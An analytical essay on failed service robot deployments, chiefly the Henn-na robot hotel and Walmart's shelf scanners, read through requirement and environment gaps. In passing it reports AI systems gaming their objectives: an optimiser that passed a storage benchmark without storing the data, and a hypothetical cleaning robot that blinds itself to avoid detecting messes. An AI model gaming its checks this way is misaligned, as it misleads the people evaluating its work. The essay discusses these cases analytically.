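# What failed service robot deployments reveal about specification gaps

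## Service robots, specifications and where a specification falls short

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, such as delivering, cleaning, greeting or scanning shelves. Hotels, shops and hospitals have deployed many of these robots, but have often removed them or kept them while staff found ways to work without them. People usually explain such a failure in one of three ways: the goal left something out, people behaved in ways nobody had planned for, or the robot's sensing failed. All three explanations depend on what the robot had to do and under what conditions, which a specification is meant to define.

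The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) classifies robots by use rather than build. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for humans or equipment, in personal or professional use. Professional tasks include inspection, surveillance, handling items, guiding people, cooking and cleaning. Medical robots form a separate class, but a robot that only carries medicines to a ward is a service robot, and the same machine becomes a personal service robot when set up to help in someone's home, as the engineers' association IEEE notes in *Service robots*.

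In *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), the International Federation of Robotics put shipments of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Transport and logistics accounted for 117,500 of them, with hospitality second and cleaning third. "Hospitality" here mostly means guidance robots, information points and telepresence machines, so a robot that brings towels to a hotel room presumably counts as transport. Sales of hospitality robots fell 11% in 2024, to more than 42,000, according to the federation's *Service robots see global growth boom*. All these figures count sales, so they include robots that buyers later stopped using.

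### Who shapes the task

ISO's *Robotics* (2023), a safety-management standard for services that robots provide among the public, defines the parties that influence what a robot does. The robot system provider may be the maker, the installer who integrates the system, or the seller. The application service provider is the organisation, such as a hospital, that plans the service and has overall responsibility for it, though it may delegate daily operation to another firm. The operator starts, monitors and stops the robot. The user is whoever benefits from the service. Everyone else in the space is a third party, who generally knows nothing about the safety of that particular robot. In a restaurant, the staff member who enters the destination and sends the robot off is the operator, and the diner is the user.

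The same standard calls the maker's assumptions about how the robot will be used the "robot use restriction". It covers the surroundings, who may use the robot (limits can concern height, age or skill), how those people must behave, what training they need and what maintenance the robot needs. The maker normally passes this on in a manual. The maker therefore describes where the robot can work, but the description of its purpose comes largely from the organisation that deploys it.

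The staff who work beside the robot may well write neither. ISO lists parties whose needs the deploying organisation must consider, including the owners of the robot and of the site, the makers and the users. The list does not mention a nurse who neither operates the robot nor receives anything from it, although the standard's general definition of an interested party could include her.

### Intent, requirements and the real workplace

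Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, take a specification to be a description of what a system should do, and they show how far logic can sharpen one. A common type of requirement asks a vehicle to reach a target and stay safe on the way. In a logic that can express timing, it reads

$$(\lozenge_{[0,T]}\,\mathsf{Target}) \land (\square_{[0,T]}\,\mathsf{Safe})$$

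where the diamond means "at some moment within T time units" and the box means "at every moment up to T". For a hospital delivery robot, *Target* could be "standing at the nurses' station" and *Safe* could be "at least half a metre from any obstacle". That is as precise as anyone could wish. It leaves open who takes the linen off the robot when it arrives. Whether the robot can satisfy it also depends on the width of the corridor and on whether people make room. Sogokon and colleagues describe a common remedy for the second problem, which is to state assumptions about the environment as part of a contract.

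A specification has two parts. The requirements record what the robot must and must not do. The assumed conditions are the surroundings and human behavior that designers took for granted when they built and tested it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a notation that relates these two parts to what lies outside them. The notation was designed for software that AI coding agents write, but it also applies to robots if what is being tested includes the machine as well as its code. The right-hand column below is an invented example.

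| Letter | Meaning | A hospital delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| I | Intent: what the people responsible for the deployment want, whether or not anyone has written it down | Nurses spend less time on linen |
| R | Requirements | Reach the ward within ten minutes and touch nothing |
| M | Assumed conditions | A clear corridor, and people who step aside |
| W | The real workplace | Beds parked along the wall, visitors who stop to take photographs |
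| P | The implementation | The robot and its software |
| E | The evaluator, meaning the acceptance procedure | Twenty runs on a quiet afternoon |

Developers revise P until

$$E(P, R, M) = \text{pass}.$$

A pass supports the claim that the robot meets R under M, but the hospital wanted a robot that serves I in W. Suppose the robot passes all twenty runs. On the ward, it arrives in nine minutes, but a nurse leaves a patient to unload it, and on busy mornings it waits behind a parked bed. These problems come from two kinds of specification gap. The nurse's interruption comes from a requirement gap, which is a difference between I and R. The waiting comes from an environment gap, which is a difference between M and W. Krentsel and colleagues call the environment gap the "model gap", where "model" does not mean a language model.

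Fixing a gap in the test conditions does not necessarily fix a gap in the requirements, or the reverse. Krentsel and colleagues illustrate this with a key-value store, a simple database that keeps values under names and returns them on request. An automated optimiser told to make one faster reached about six times the throughput without storing the values it was given. The benchmark's values were predictable, so it stored only a seed, a starting number from which it could regenerate them. The requirements did not include keeping whatever clients put in the store, and the test conditions did not include unpredictable values. Better test data would not have supplied the missing requirement. Similarly, the hospital could move its trial to the real corridor on a Monday morning and, if it still judged the robot by the ten-minute rule alone, pass one that takes nurses away from patients.

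A robot may also fail to meet R under the conditions described in M. This performance shortfall is a different kind of problem, because the specification was adequate. Krentsel and colleagues call it an evaluation gap when the acceptance test misses such a shortfall. A sound proof can in principle close this gap, because it can cover every case that a fixed R and M allow.

They argue that in an open and changing setting, no such certificate is available for either specification gap. People can often judge a concrete act more easily than they can state the rule behind it, and they learn what they want by watching the system work. A manager may see the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. For the assumed conditions, the obstacle is logical. Reasoning inside M cannot reveal what M omits, and the same problem applies to any larger M. Tightly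 bounded problems are exceptions. An 8-bit adder must output (x + y) mod 256, and an engineer can write down that rule and all 65,536 pairs of inputs. Even then, the proof would not cover the adder's timing or heat.

The argument seems right, but a gap may be narrow even if nobody can certify that it is closed. The gap is probably narrow for a robot that follows a fixed route through an empty basement at night.

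### Where the gaps come from

Krentsel and colleagues trace requirement gaps to omission, ambiguity, conflict and change. Hypothetical robot requirements illustrate each cause. "Bring towels to the room door" omits who loads the robot. "Greet every guest" is ambiguous, since the front desk may mean once per stay and the programmer once per face in view. If a floor cleaner must finish the aisle before opening time and also stop for anyone nearby, those requirements conflict unless someone has decided which comes first. Change can leave a requirement out of step with the intent it once matched, as when a hospital that liked its robot's spoken warnings adopts a quiet-nights policy a year later.

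Environment gaps arise in a less orderly way, and much of the reason is people. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the British Highway Code, which asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. An engineer turning this into a rule for a machine must make assumptions about what other drivers will do. If a real driver violates those assumptions, the whole system may no longer be safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues think this difficulty arises to some extent in every open environment, and a hotel lobby is one.

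The assumed conditions also include assumptions about the test. If the maker's engineers play the customers in a trial, anyone relying on the results is assuming that customers behave like engineers. Assumptions can also stop being true. A robot that suited a hotel lobby in spring may not suit it after the hotel moves the furniture, and in that case it was not a mistake to accept the robot originally.

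Well before the present wave of deployments, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used a fictional office-cleaning robot to illustrate five kinds of accident. The robot knocks over a vase because doing so lets it clean faster. It is rewarded for an office free of messes, so it switches off its vision to avoid finding any. It cannot ask often enough whether a stray object belongs to somebody, so it may treat a mobile phone like a sweet wrapper. It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Finally, it carries habits from the office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

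The vase and the disabled vision are requirement gaps, and the factory floor is an environment gap. The other two fit the scheme less well, because they concern how a robot learns, and a robot with a fixed route and a script does not learn on the job. Nor does such a robot have a reward to game. It can still knock over the vase, if nobody wrote down that vases matter. (Whether more capable systems exploit gaps that a scripted machine would merely fall into is a separate question.)

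### How car engineers draw the line

The car industry arrived at a similar distinction through its work on safety. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing in them is broken. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults. ISO 21448 divides the causes of dangerous behaviour without a fault into two kinds. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's short range, that contributes to it.

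Either kind can have no effect until a "triggering condition" activates it. ISO (2022) gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the poor recognition.

ISO 21448 does not separate requirement gaps from environment gaps, though its two examples of insufficient specification include one of each. In one, an incomplete rule about following distance lets a car drive too close to the vehicle in front, which is a requirement gap. In the other, the system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody put that sign into the specification, which is better described as an environment gap. A carmaker can perhaps treat the two as one, since it controls both halves of the specification. With a service robot, the maker supplies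 one half and the hotel much of the other, so the type of gap determines who has something to fix.

Two more ideas from the standard apply well to service robots. The "operational design domain" is the set of conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, and ISO adds that "designed" here means "specified". A plainer name for robots is "operating conditions", the stated limits of place, time, surroundings and users within which a robot may work. Under ISO 21448, engineers also have to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a highway function in town, where it misses a stop sign. The standard excludes deliberate abuse, but that exclusion would be hard to defend in a shop, where anybody can walk up to the robot.

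The concept of insufficiency borrowed from ISO 21448 covers only hazards, so a robot that neither harms nor helps anyone has no insufficiency in that sense. For its failure to help to count as a specification gap, the intent has to include usefulness.

### The three everyday explanations

In these terms, an underspecified goal is a requirement gap. Unanticipated human behaviour is an environment gap, because the assumed conditions include people's actions as well as the width of the corridor.

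"Brittle perception" is hard to classify because the phrase describes a symptom. Suppose sunlight in a hotel lobby blinds a robot's camera. This is a performance shortfall if the maker had stated that the robot works in daylight, and an environment gap if nobody mentioned sunlight. It is also an environment gap if the manual rules out direct sun and the hotel stations the robot by the window anyway, because the real lobby differs from the assumed conditions. In that case, though, the hotel could have closed the gap by reading the manual.

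When a robot's camera can't see, the type of failure depends on what the manual says, and each type has a different remedy. If the camera falls short of what the manual promises, the maker needs to improve it or promise less. If the manual doesn't mention the condition that blinded the camera, the robot needs trials in more lobbies. If the manual rules out placing the robot by a window, someone needs to move it.

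### Withdrawal and workaround

Withdrawals and workarounds both show that a deployment has failed. In a withdrawal, the organisation that deployed a robot removes it from service. A workaround is a practice that staff or customers use to get the work done despite the robot or without it, as when a porter goes on carrying linen by hand because the robot is late. Krentsel and colleagues count a deployed system as misbehaving when the people with authority over it reject what it does, and withdrawal is such a rejection. A workaround is also a rejection, but by people without that authority, such as the porter, and it can go on for years before anyone who could change the requirements learns of it.

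Both signs can mislead. A hotel may return a good robot because the lease became too expensive, and staff may avoid a good robot out of habit. Neither sign is enough to identify the cause. A withdrawal can result from a requirement gap, an environment gap, a performance shortfall or some mixture, and telling them apart takes evidence about what the organisation wanted, what it wrote down and what the robot encountered in use.

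## How a cause is assigned, worked through on the robot hotel in Japan

Four questions help to sort such evidence. Each imagines the deployment with one thing changed and asks what would have happened.

1. Would the trouble remain if the robot did its written task perfectly? If so, there is a requirement gap.
2. Would the trouble vanish if the people and the building had been as the designers assumed? If so, there is an environment gap.
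3. Would the trouble vanish if the robot sensed its surroundings perfectly? If so, perception played a part, and the maker's stated conditions determine whether to call it a performance shortfall or an environment gap.
4. Would the robot have gone anyway, because of cost, management or the supplier? If so, the specification does not explain the withdrawal, or not by itself.

The answers to the questions about the task, the assumptions and the sensing help explain a problem, such as a late delivery. Asking whether the robot would have been withdrawn anyway helps explain a withdrawal, since a robot can cause problems every day and still be withdrawn for an unrelated reason. When a company ends a supplier's contract, as Walmart did with its shelf-scanning robots, outsiders have to work out how much the robots' performance contributed to the decision. More than one question can be answered yes,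 because most problems need more than one condition to occur.

Hotels and shops rarely publish what they asked a robot to do, so the written task is often hard to find. The nearest substitute is usually the maker's product description. These descriptions list what the robot can do but rarely what it must not do, so an investigator who relies on them will find requirement gaps too easily. Reading the task too broadly leads to the opposite error. If the task was "look after the guest", a robot that did it perfectly could never cause trouble, so no requirement gap could exist.

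### A cancellation with no trouble behind it

Sometimes a deployment is cancelled before the robot is used. *Into the Wild* (Ashkenazi, Skantze and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team led from the University of Glasgow tried to place a multilingual talking robot in a university's student support centre. The team sat beside the support officers to learn what students asked, and arranged with the centre's manager to start in January 2024, when many new students arrive. Shortly before then, the management changed for the second time in the project. The new managers regarded the earlier agreements as void and cancelled the deployment by email.

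Rebuilding the relationship took several months. The researchers explained that they needed only a table, and showed videos of the robot and every dialogue it could hold. The study then went ahead just before the 2024/25 academic year.

The robot had not yet met a student in January, so there was no problem to which the first three questions could apply. Ashkenazi and colleagues mention no redesign between the cancellation and the eventual study. The differences they report are in who had authority and what those people had seen. The new managers seem to have wanted to know what they were agreeing to. If they had asked for a different task, there would be a convincing case that the intent had changed and that this was a requirement gap.

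The team's other site, a charity's drop-in service for refugees and asylum seekers, fits the objection better because talking to the staff there changed the specification. Staff refused to have the robot in the room where they helped visitors, but accepted it in the lounge. They also steered the researchers towards helping visitors use a bicycle-hire app, a task visitors needed help with.

### Which failures become known

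A robot that wakes a snoring guest makes a good newspaper story, and so does a shop that gives up on Pepper, a humanoid greeter. But when a hospital returns a floor-cleaning robot at the end of its lease, probably nobody outside the hospital hears about it. Successes reach the press differently, because makers and their customers tend to publicise a deployment when it opens, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

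Academic research also tends to miss failed deployments, because researchers need the host's permission to study a site, and a host that has already removed its robots has little to show them. *Into the Wild* is unusual in presenting itself as a failure report, but both of its sites eventually took the robot.

The hotel trade's most famous withdrawal, in which a Japanese hotel removed 158 robots, equals less than 0.4% of the hospitality robots that the International Federation of Robotics counted as sold in 2024. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of robots that buyers withdrew. Continued buying suggests that many customers are satisfied, but a market can also grow through first-time buyers who have not yet discovered the robots' problems. The fall in hospitality sales in 2024 is just as hard to interpret.

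The documented cases can therefore show how deployments fail, but they are a poor guide to how often. What happened at the robot hotel in Japan is no basis for estimating how likely the one planned in Shenzhen is to fail.

### From about ten planned robots to 243

The Henn-na Hotel stands beside Huis Ten Bosch, a theme park in Sasebo, in a rural area that is short of workers. Its name means "strange hotel" and plays on a word for change. The hotel belongs to the travel company H.I.S., whose president, Hideo Sawada, conceived the project.

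The intent is unusually well documented. In a January 2015 press release, *スマートホテルプロジェクトについて*, the Huis Ten Bosch park promised a low-cost hotel that would combine comfort with the highest productivity in the world. It planned to reduce labour costs with automation and service robots, and promised guests enjoyable conversations with robots that had a certain warmth. Reducing labour and entertaining guests can conflict, because someone still has to charge a robot that only entertains.

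The release described plans for three reception robots, one or two service robots, two porters, a luggage-locker robot and several cleaners, about ten machines in all. Guests would control their rooms from a tablet. The hotel opened on 17 July 2015 with 72 rooms and around 80 robots.

Most of the difference comes from the talking doll at each bedside. Sharp, the electronics company, developed the doll with the park and modeled it on the park's tulip mascot, Churi. According to JEITA's *コンシェルジュロボット「ちゅーりーロボ」及び「ポーターロボット」* (2015), Sharp's entry in an industry collection of regional projects, the company had supplied 72 dolls and planned to have 144 once the second wing opened. About nine in ten of the hotel's first robots were therefore these dolls.

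After the opening drew a good response, the hotel added more robots for entertainment, including humanoid and dog robots that danced in the lobby, and the total reached 243. In January 2019, the *Wall Street Journal* reporters Alastair Gale and Takashi Mochizuki revealed to English readers that the hotel had removed more than half of them. *The World's First Robot Hotel Is Looking For A Few Good Humans* (Low, 2019) reposts their article. The news was already some months old in Japan. The travel blog post *What's Happening to Henn na Hotel?* (2019), drawing on the Japanese press, says the number of robots fell from 243 to 85, and the number of kinds from 27 to 15.

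In total, the hotel removed 158 robots. If Sharp delivered the second batch of dolls as planned, 144 of them were Churi dolls, and the well-known removal was mostly one decision about one product. The blog post describes most of the removed robots as entertainers, which fits these numbers only if "most" refers to kinds of robot or if the dolls count as entertainers. Either way, the number of robots removed is a poor measure of how many different things went wrong.

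Staffing figures are harder to reconcile. The hotel's manager, Takeyoshi Oe, gave one in *Smart, Weird and Wonderful* (2016), an article in the government magazine Highlighting Japan. *I spent a night at the robot hotel in Nagasaki* (Fong, 2016) reported another from a visit that June, when Oe hoped to need only two or three people, for emergencies. Later figures come from a tourism lecturer interviewed by Raconteur and from Gale's interview in NHPR's *This Time Humans Triumph Over Robots As They Take Back Hotel Jobs* (2019). *ロボットホテルの可能性と課題* (Kodama, 2020), a Japanese study of the chain's business model, adds figures for two newer branches.

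| Hotel | Staff | Rooms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hotel, by Oe's estimate | About 22 | 72 | Highlighting Japan |
| Sasebo, early 2016 | 10 always on site | 72 | Highlighting Japan |
| Sasebo, June 2016 | 12 | Not given | Fong |
| Sasebo, before the removals | 30, later cut to 7 | 140 | Raconteur |
| Sasebo, during the robot troubles | 7 | Not given | NHPR |
| Maihama Tokyo Bay | 7 | 100 | Kodama |
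| Tokyo Haneda | 10 | 200 | Kodama |

Some of these numbers may count only the people on shift, while others count everyone on the payroll. Keeping ten people on site around the clock could well take 30 employees. Oe's comparison with an ordinary hotel also gives the robots too much credit, because the hotel had other practices that could save a good deal of labour without robots. Guests checked themselves in, most rooms had a tablet instead of a television, and cleaning and bedmaking cost extra.

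Gale described seven remaining staff who spent most of their time recharging robots or helping guests when robots failed, and who worked overtime to keep up. According to Raconteur, the hotel eventually had to increase its staff again.

### How good the evidence is

Much of what English-language readers know about the hotel comes from the *Journal* article. The Verge's *Japan's robot hotel lays off half the robots* (2019) retold it, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists that retelling as a report. Five articles about a snoring guest may therefore all describe the same guest. Some details also changed in later accounts. *Japan hotel fires 'annoying' robot staff and replaces them with humans* (Guno, 2019) placed the hotel in Tokyo and reported that its reception dinosaurs were about to be removed. A case summary by Best Practice AI also describes the hotel withdrawing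 them, but NHPR's broadcast reported that they had stayed.

Guest reviews provide an independent check. Tung and Au analysed 329 reviews that mentioned robots at four hotels, written between September 2015 and April 2017, in *Exploring Customer Experiences with Robotics in Hospitality* (2018). A South Korean guest, presumably at Sasebo, wrote that the robot in the room suddenly started up late at night, so they switched it off to sleep. This review appeared well over a year before the *Journal* article. Tung and Au also found delighted guests, many of them parents. They chose not to calculate the share of favourable reviews because the sample was small and the figure could mislead.

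In *What causes the adoption failure of service robots?*, Bhimasta and Kuo (2019) analyzed 250 reviews of the Henn-na Hotel from four booking sites, all of them negative. They sorted the complaints into six themes, including human intervention, usefulness and embodiment (the robot's physical form), and drew six recommendations for designers. The themes are a good record of what annoyed guests, but it is less certain that they caused the failure, because guests who enjoyed their stay may have needed just as much human help.

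Such themes also classify failures by what the guest experienced. "Human intervention" could cover an unreadable passport, a flat battery and a question outside the script, which need different fixes. Tung and Au's five headings, which include emotion and feeling of security, have the same limitation for finding causes.

The research group AIR (Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility) visited the hotel and conducted interviews there before the removals. *「変なホテル」訪問* (AIR, 2016) reports that the management had redefined good service as productive service that does not intrude on the guest. It also reports that using the robots required ingenuity in the workplace's layout, technology and skills, and that some interactions between robots, employees and guests had settled down while others had not. *Analysis of robot hotel* (Osawa, Ema and colleagues, 2017) also examines how work was reorganised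 around robots. Research on the work is valuable because reviewers mostly see the lobby and their own room, but interviews from 2016 cannot establish why the hotel removed robots two years later.

Direct observation does not depend on anyone's memory. For *Konnichiwa, Mr. Robot*, Leung (2022) sat in the lobby of the chain's Hamamatsucho branch in Tokyo for an hour on each of two evenings in May 2018, three weeks after it opened. She recorded where people stood, what they did and what she overheard. She saw 24 people in 11 groups. Four groups were arriving guests and seven had come in to look. Two of the guest groups, three people in total, agreed to an interview. Most visitors smiled or praised the robots, but kept their distance and were disappointed by how little the robots could do. Because the study had one observer, two hours of observation and only Asian visitors, it is better evidence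 of what can happen at a robot reception than of how often it happens.

### Running the questions on each machine

The table applies the questions to one trouble per machine.

| Machine and trouble | Does it remain if the robot does its written task perfectly? | Does it vanish if people and building are as assumed? | Does it vanish with perfect sensing? | Would the robot have gone anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
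| Bedside doll wakes a snoring guest | Yes, since the published task does not require silence | Yes | Yes | Probably, in time |
| Concierge cannot answer questions about flights | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Reception dinosaurs leave passports to the staff | Yes | Yes, but only without foreign guests | Partly, with a reliable scanner | It apparently stayed |
| Porters cannot reach most rooms | Depends on how the task defines "the room" | Yes | No | Unclear |

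#### The bedside doll

Yoshihisa Ishikawa, a guest whom Gale and Mochizuki interviewed, woke every few hours to the doll's voice saying, "Sorry, I couldn't catch that. Could you repeat your request?" By six in the morning he had worked out that his own snoring was triggering it.

Three things had to be true at once:

$$\text{woken} = \text{guest snores} \land \text{doll takes snoring for speech} \land \text{doll may speak at night}$$

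The symbol ∧ means "and", so making any one of the three false lets the guest sleep. Better sound recognition would have been enough, and so would a rule of silence at night. Someone who blames the speech recognition and someone who blames the missing rule are therefore both right that fixing it would have prevented the problem. The questions can help identify every place where a change would have been enough, but they don't determine which one is *the* cause.

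The choice between remedies has to rest on something else, such as the drawbacks of each and what other problems it would solve. A recogniser that ignored snoring would still respond to guests talking to each other. Gizmodo's *Robots Ruin Robot Hotel* quotes a reviewer who complained in 2016 that the doll spoke during conversations yet could not help when needed. A rule of silence would deal with snorers, sleep-talkers and late conversations. But if the doll also stopped listening, guests could no longer use it to turn off the light from bed. The doll could perhaps have obeyed clear commands at night and ignored everything else without apologising.

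Sharp advertised voice control of lights, alarms and weather reports, and a doll could do all of those perfectly and still talk at night. AIR's finding that the hotel valued unintrusive service suggests that quiet was part of the intent, so there was a requirement gap. There was probably an environment gap too, if the designers assumed that sounds near the bed would be requests. Oe announced in 2016 that the hotel had improved the doll to respond to any voice, regardless of age or sex. The published descriptions do not cover sounds other than voices.

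Ishikawa could also have switched the doll off, as the South Korean reviewer did, but he was not sure how. In 2017, another guest, Atsushi Nishiguchi, looked for a telephone to call reception after an angry exchange with Churi. He found none, because the hotel expected Churi to handle requests, so he called the hotel's main number on his own phone. Highlighting Japan had described a room tablet that let guests speak to staff, so either the tablet had lost that function or Nishiguchi did not know about it.

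Other complaints are difficult to classify because the written task is uncertain. Some guests could not get Churi to tell them when the theme park opened. Sharp's short list does not include park information, which would make this a requirement gap. However, the doll listed park information among its functions when Fong used it in June 2016. If that information was meant to include opening times, the doll was failing at its stated task. Fong also had trouble with language, needing several attempts in English to get the lights turned off.

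Kodama also wonders whether the people who programmed the robots simply assumed that guests wanted a lot of communication. She cites a survey of about 1,000 consumers in Japan, in which 483 disliked it when shop staff made small talk about where they came from and 51 liked it. If the programmers assumed this wrongly, a perfectly fluent Churi might have annoyed people more. This seems plausible for business travellers who want to sleep, but less so for families, some of whom wrote in online reviews that their children had fun with the doll.

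#### The concierge

The hotel removed its main concierge robot because guests asked it about flight schedules and attractions in nearby cities. According to Highlighting Japan, the robot's job was to give information about the hotel and the park. It could have done that job perfectly and still left those guests without an answer.

Perfect speech recognition would not have helped either, so this case is clearer than the doll's. A robot that recognises every word of a question about flights still needs a timetable to answer it. Fong saw the same contrast with Nao, a small humanoid in the lobby. It told her where and when to have breakfast, but when she asked whether it could dance, it only blinked.

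The trouble is a requirement gap if the hotel wanted its concierge robot to answer ordinary travel questions, and an environment gap if the designers expected guests to ask only about the hotel. Both descriptions seem right, but they suggest different remedies. The hotel could widen the robot's task or narrow what guests ask. The Sasebo hotel widened the service by making a person available in the lobby. At Hamamatsucho, Leung found a sheet of sentences beside the concierge robot for guests to read aloud, an attempt to narrow the questions. A young man from Hong Kong got it to work by reading slowly and repeating himself.

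#### The reception dinosaurs

The robots at the Sasebo desk, two velociraptors and a humanoid woman, did less of the check-in than their position suggested. In the procedure Kodama describes, a guest presses a numbered button and the robot gives instructions. The guest then writes a name on a form, posts it, and types the name into a separate terminal, which issues the key card.

Foreign guests also needed their passports copied. The dinosaur robot could not do this, so a staff member came out from behind a curtain to do it. Better instructions from the robot would not have helped. The problem would not have arisen if every guest had been Japanese, but the hotel had set out to attract foreign tourists. Passport copying therefore belonged in the requirements, and its omission can hardly be blamed on unforeseen workplace conditions.

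Sensing problems may have contributed. According to Gizmodo, one guest wrote on TripAdvisor in 2017 that the robots had trouble scanning non-Japanese passports. In Hamamatsucho, the chain used self-service kiosks to scan passports, beside two humanlike robots whose sensors triggered recorded messages. When the kiosk failed to find the booking of the young man and his mother, they pressed a button for a human and spent 15 minutes in the lobby in total. The other three groups of guests took four or five minutes.

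Those robots had no speech recognition. One man loudly greeted a robot receptionist twice and looked disappointed when it did not respond. An arriving guest said hello to it and was surprised by the silence. People tend to greet something with a humanlike face, so the robot's appearance created a demand that its task did not include. Better microphones would not have helped, because the robots had no software to interpret speech.

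Guests either held the dinosaurs to that expectation less or forgave them more. The mother in Leung's study disliked the humanlike robots and preferred the dinosaur at another branch because it was more fun. If the hotel intended the robots partly to amuse guests, a dinosaur could still be worth keeping even if it needed a human to copy passports.

#### The luggage carriers

Sharp's two porters could carry up to 50 kilograms and guide a guest to the room number entered on a touchscreen. One worked well for Fong in June 2016, staying just ahead of her however slowly she walked and leaving by itself once she had taken her bag. By the time of the *Journal* article, both were out of use because they could reach only about two dozen of the more than 100 rooms.

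The porter robots needed flat floors, and rain on the way to the annexe buildings could make them malfunction. Nobody had behaved unexpectedly, so the question about assumptions has to cover the building as well as the people in it. Better sensors would not have got a 90-kilogram robot over a step. The press release of January 2015 had already announced the annexe, a second wing planned for 2016, so whoever approved the porters could have compared their routes with the plans.

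Whether this was also a performance shortfall depends on how the task was worded. If the hotel required delivery to every room, the porters failed a stated requirement. If it required delivery only where the floor was flat, they met the requirement, even though most guests carried their own bags.

Guests also complained that the porters were slow and noisy and got stuck trying to pass each other. Perfect sensing might not stop them getting stuck, because two robots can detect each other accurately and still lack a rule about which one backs up. A trial with one porter would not have revealed this problem. Kamiyama and Matsuoka (2025), in *Interim Research Report of the SIP Project*, found that reception, cleaning and serving robots lightened work in Japanese resort hotels, but that steps, noise and safety were still problems.

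The Sasebo hotel's other luggage robot worked well. It was a large industrial arm behind thick glass that put bags into storage boxes and took them out again. Its task was easy to state, and nobody could walk into its workspace. The arm faced few of the conditions that caused the porter robots to fail, even though both moved suitcases.

### Why the robots went

The hotel's managers gave several reasons for the removals. The Japanese reports collected in *What's Happening to Henn na Hotel?* mention outdated technology, the difficulty of maintaining and charging so many machines, and guests who were unhappy with them. Oe told the *Journal* that four years was a long time for a device like Churi when many people replace their phones every couple of years, and that the hotel had to weigh the cost of frequent upgrades. Managers know more about this than any guest does, but they also have a reason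 to prefer an explanation based on ageing technology, because it makes the original decision look sound.

The logic of the withdrawal differs from that of the snoring. Suppose that either complaints or age would have been enough to remove the doll:

$$\text{removed} = \text{too many complaints} \lor \text{too old to keep}$$

The symbol ∨ means "or". If both reasons were true, the doll would have been removed even without the complaints, and even if it had been newer. An investigator who asked only whether the removal would have happened without each reason would have to conclude that neither mattered. Finding that the doll would have been removed anyway should therefore reduce confidence that the specification explains the withdrawal, without ruling it out. The snoring was a real specification gap whether or not Churi was due for retirement.

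Kodama reports that the chain replaced Churi with RoBoHoN, a newer talking robot. Sharp makes both, so a break with the supplier probably doesn't explain Churi's removal. The replacement also suggests that the company still wanted a talking robot in the room and thought a better one could do the job. Kodama lists 16 kinds of robot as no longer in use, including the concierge and the porters, while the Japanese press figures imply 12.

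### The chain since the removals

The hotel chain continued to operate after the removals. Leung counted 17 hotels in operation by 2021, with openings in Seoul and New York scheduled for the following year, although Raconteur's article claims that plans for more robot hotels never materialised.

The designs changed at some of the new branches. MCPC's *コミュニケーションロボットによるホテルソリューション* describes RoBoHoN at hotels that opened in Osaka and Kyoto in early 2019. At two front desks, guests choose a topic from a tablet menu in one of four languages and the robot speaks the answer, so accents no longer matter. In one Osaka lobby, 19 of the robots dance every hour from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m., which suggests that someone had specified quiet hours.

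According to *Want a Different Kind of Work Trip?*, management had settled on a mix of humans and robots a decade after the first hotel opened. About 150 robots worked at check-in desks or in guest rooms across 14 hotels in Japan. At two branches, RoBoHoN controlled the lights and air conditioning and answered common questions, such as the check-out time. Robots are still part of the marketing. In April 2026 the Asakusabashi branch in Tokyo began offering a room with eight body-care products, and PR Times' *'Henn na Hotel' and 'Dr. Air' Create a Healing Recovery Space* (2026) described the hotel as advanced and robot-staffed.

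Those 150 robots average about 11 per hotel, close to the roughly ten that the park had planned for Sasebo before it put a doll beside every bed. The number may vary widely between hotels. Kodama counted 140 robots at the Maihama branch alone a few years earlier, so either that branch has removed most of them or the two counts include different machines.

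## Goals that left out what the shop needed

The concierge robot at Sasebo could do its whole job and still not give a guest a flight time. Robots in shops and restaurants have had the same problem, sometimes while scoring well on every published measure.

A grocer wants customers to find what they came for. No robot maker can promise that, because the maker doesn't control the deliveries, the back room or the staff rota. So the two sides tend to settle on a part of the job that the robot can do alone and that both can measure, such as photographing every shelf and reporting the gaps. The robot does this well, but somebody has to read the report, find the missing items and make time to put them out. If nobody does, the shelves stay empty even though the report is accurate.

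The number of gaps found is a proxy measure, which people track in place of the real goal because it is easy to count. A robot maker has good reason to prefer a proxy, since if its pay depended on soup sales, a few late trucks could cost it a month's income.

### Walmart's shelf scanners

Bossa Nova Robotics began in 2005 as a spin-off from Carnegie Mellon University and made robot toys before it made shelf scanners. Its founder, Sarjoun Skaff, tells the story in the Supply Chain LEAD Podcast's *The Bossa Nova Shelf Scanning Robot Story (Part 1)* (2024). At a trade fair in January 2013, the company showed a robot that balanced on a ball, and retailers queued to ask whether it could photograph their shelves and report what was out of stock. Skaff thought this would take nine to 12 months, but it took five years, partly because the finished robot's 15 cameras had to read barcodes on price tags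 and see products pushed to the back of a shelf.

In Walmart's trial, one robot per store went down every aisle three times a day, checking more than 150,000 products. *Why Walmart Is Testing Robots In Stores* (Vanian, 2018) points out that the robot could not refill shelves or correct prices, so a clerk had to. Walmart had the robots in 50 stores in 2017 and added 300 stores in April 2019. In January 2020 it announced another 650, for a planned total of 1,000, according to *Bossa Nova robots will be in 1,000 Walmart stores this year* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2020).

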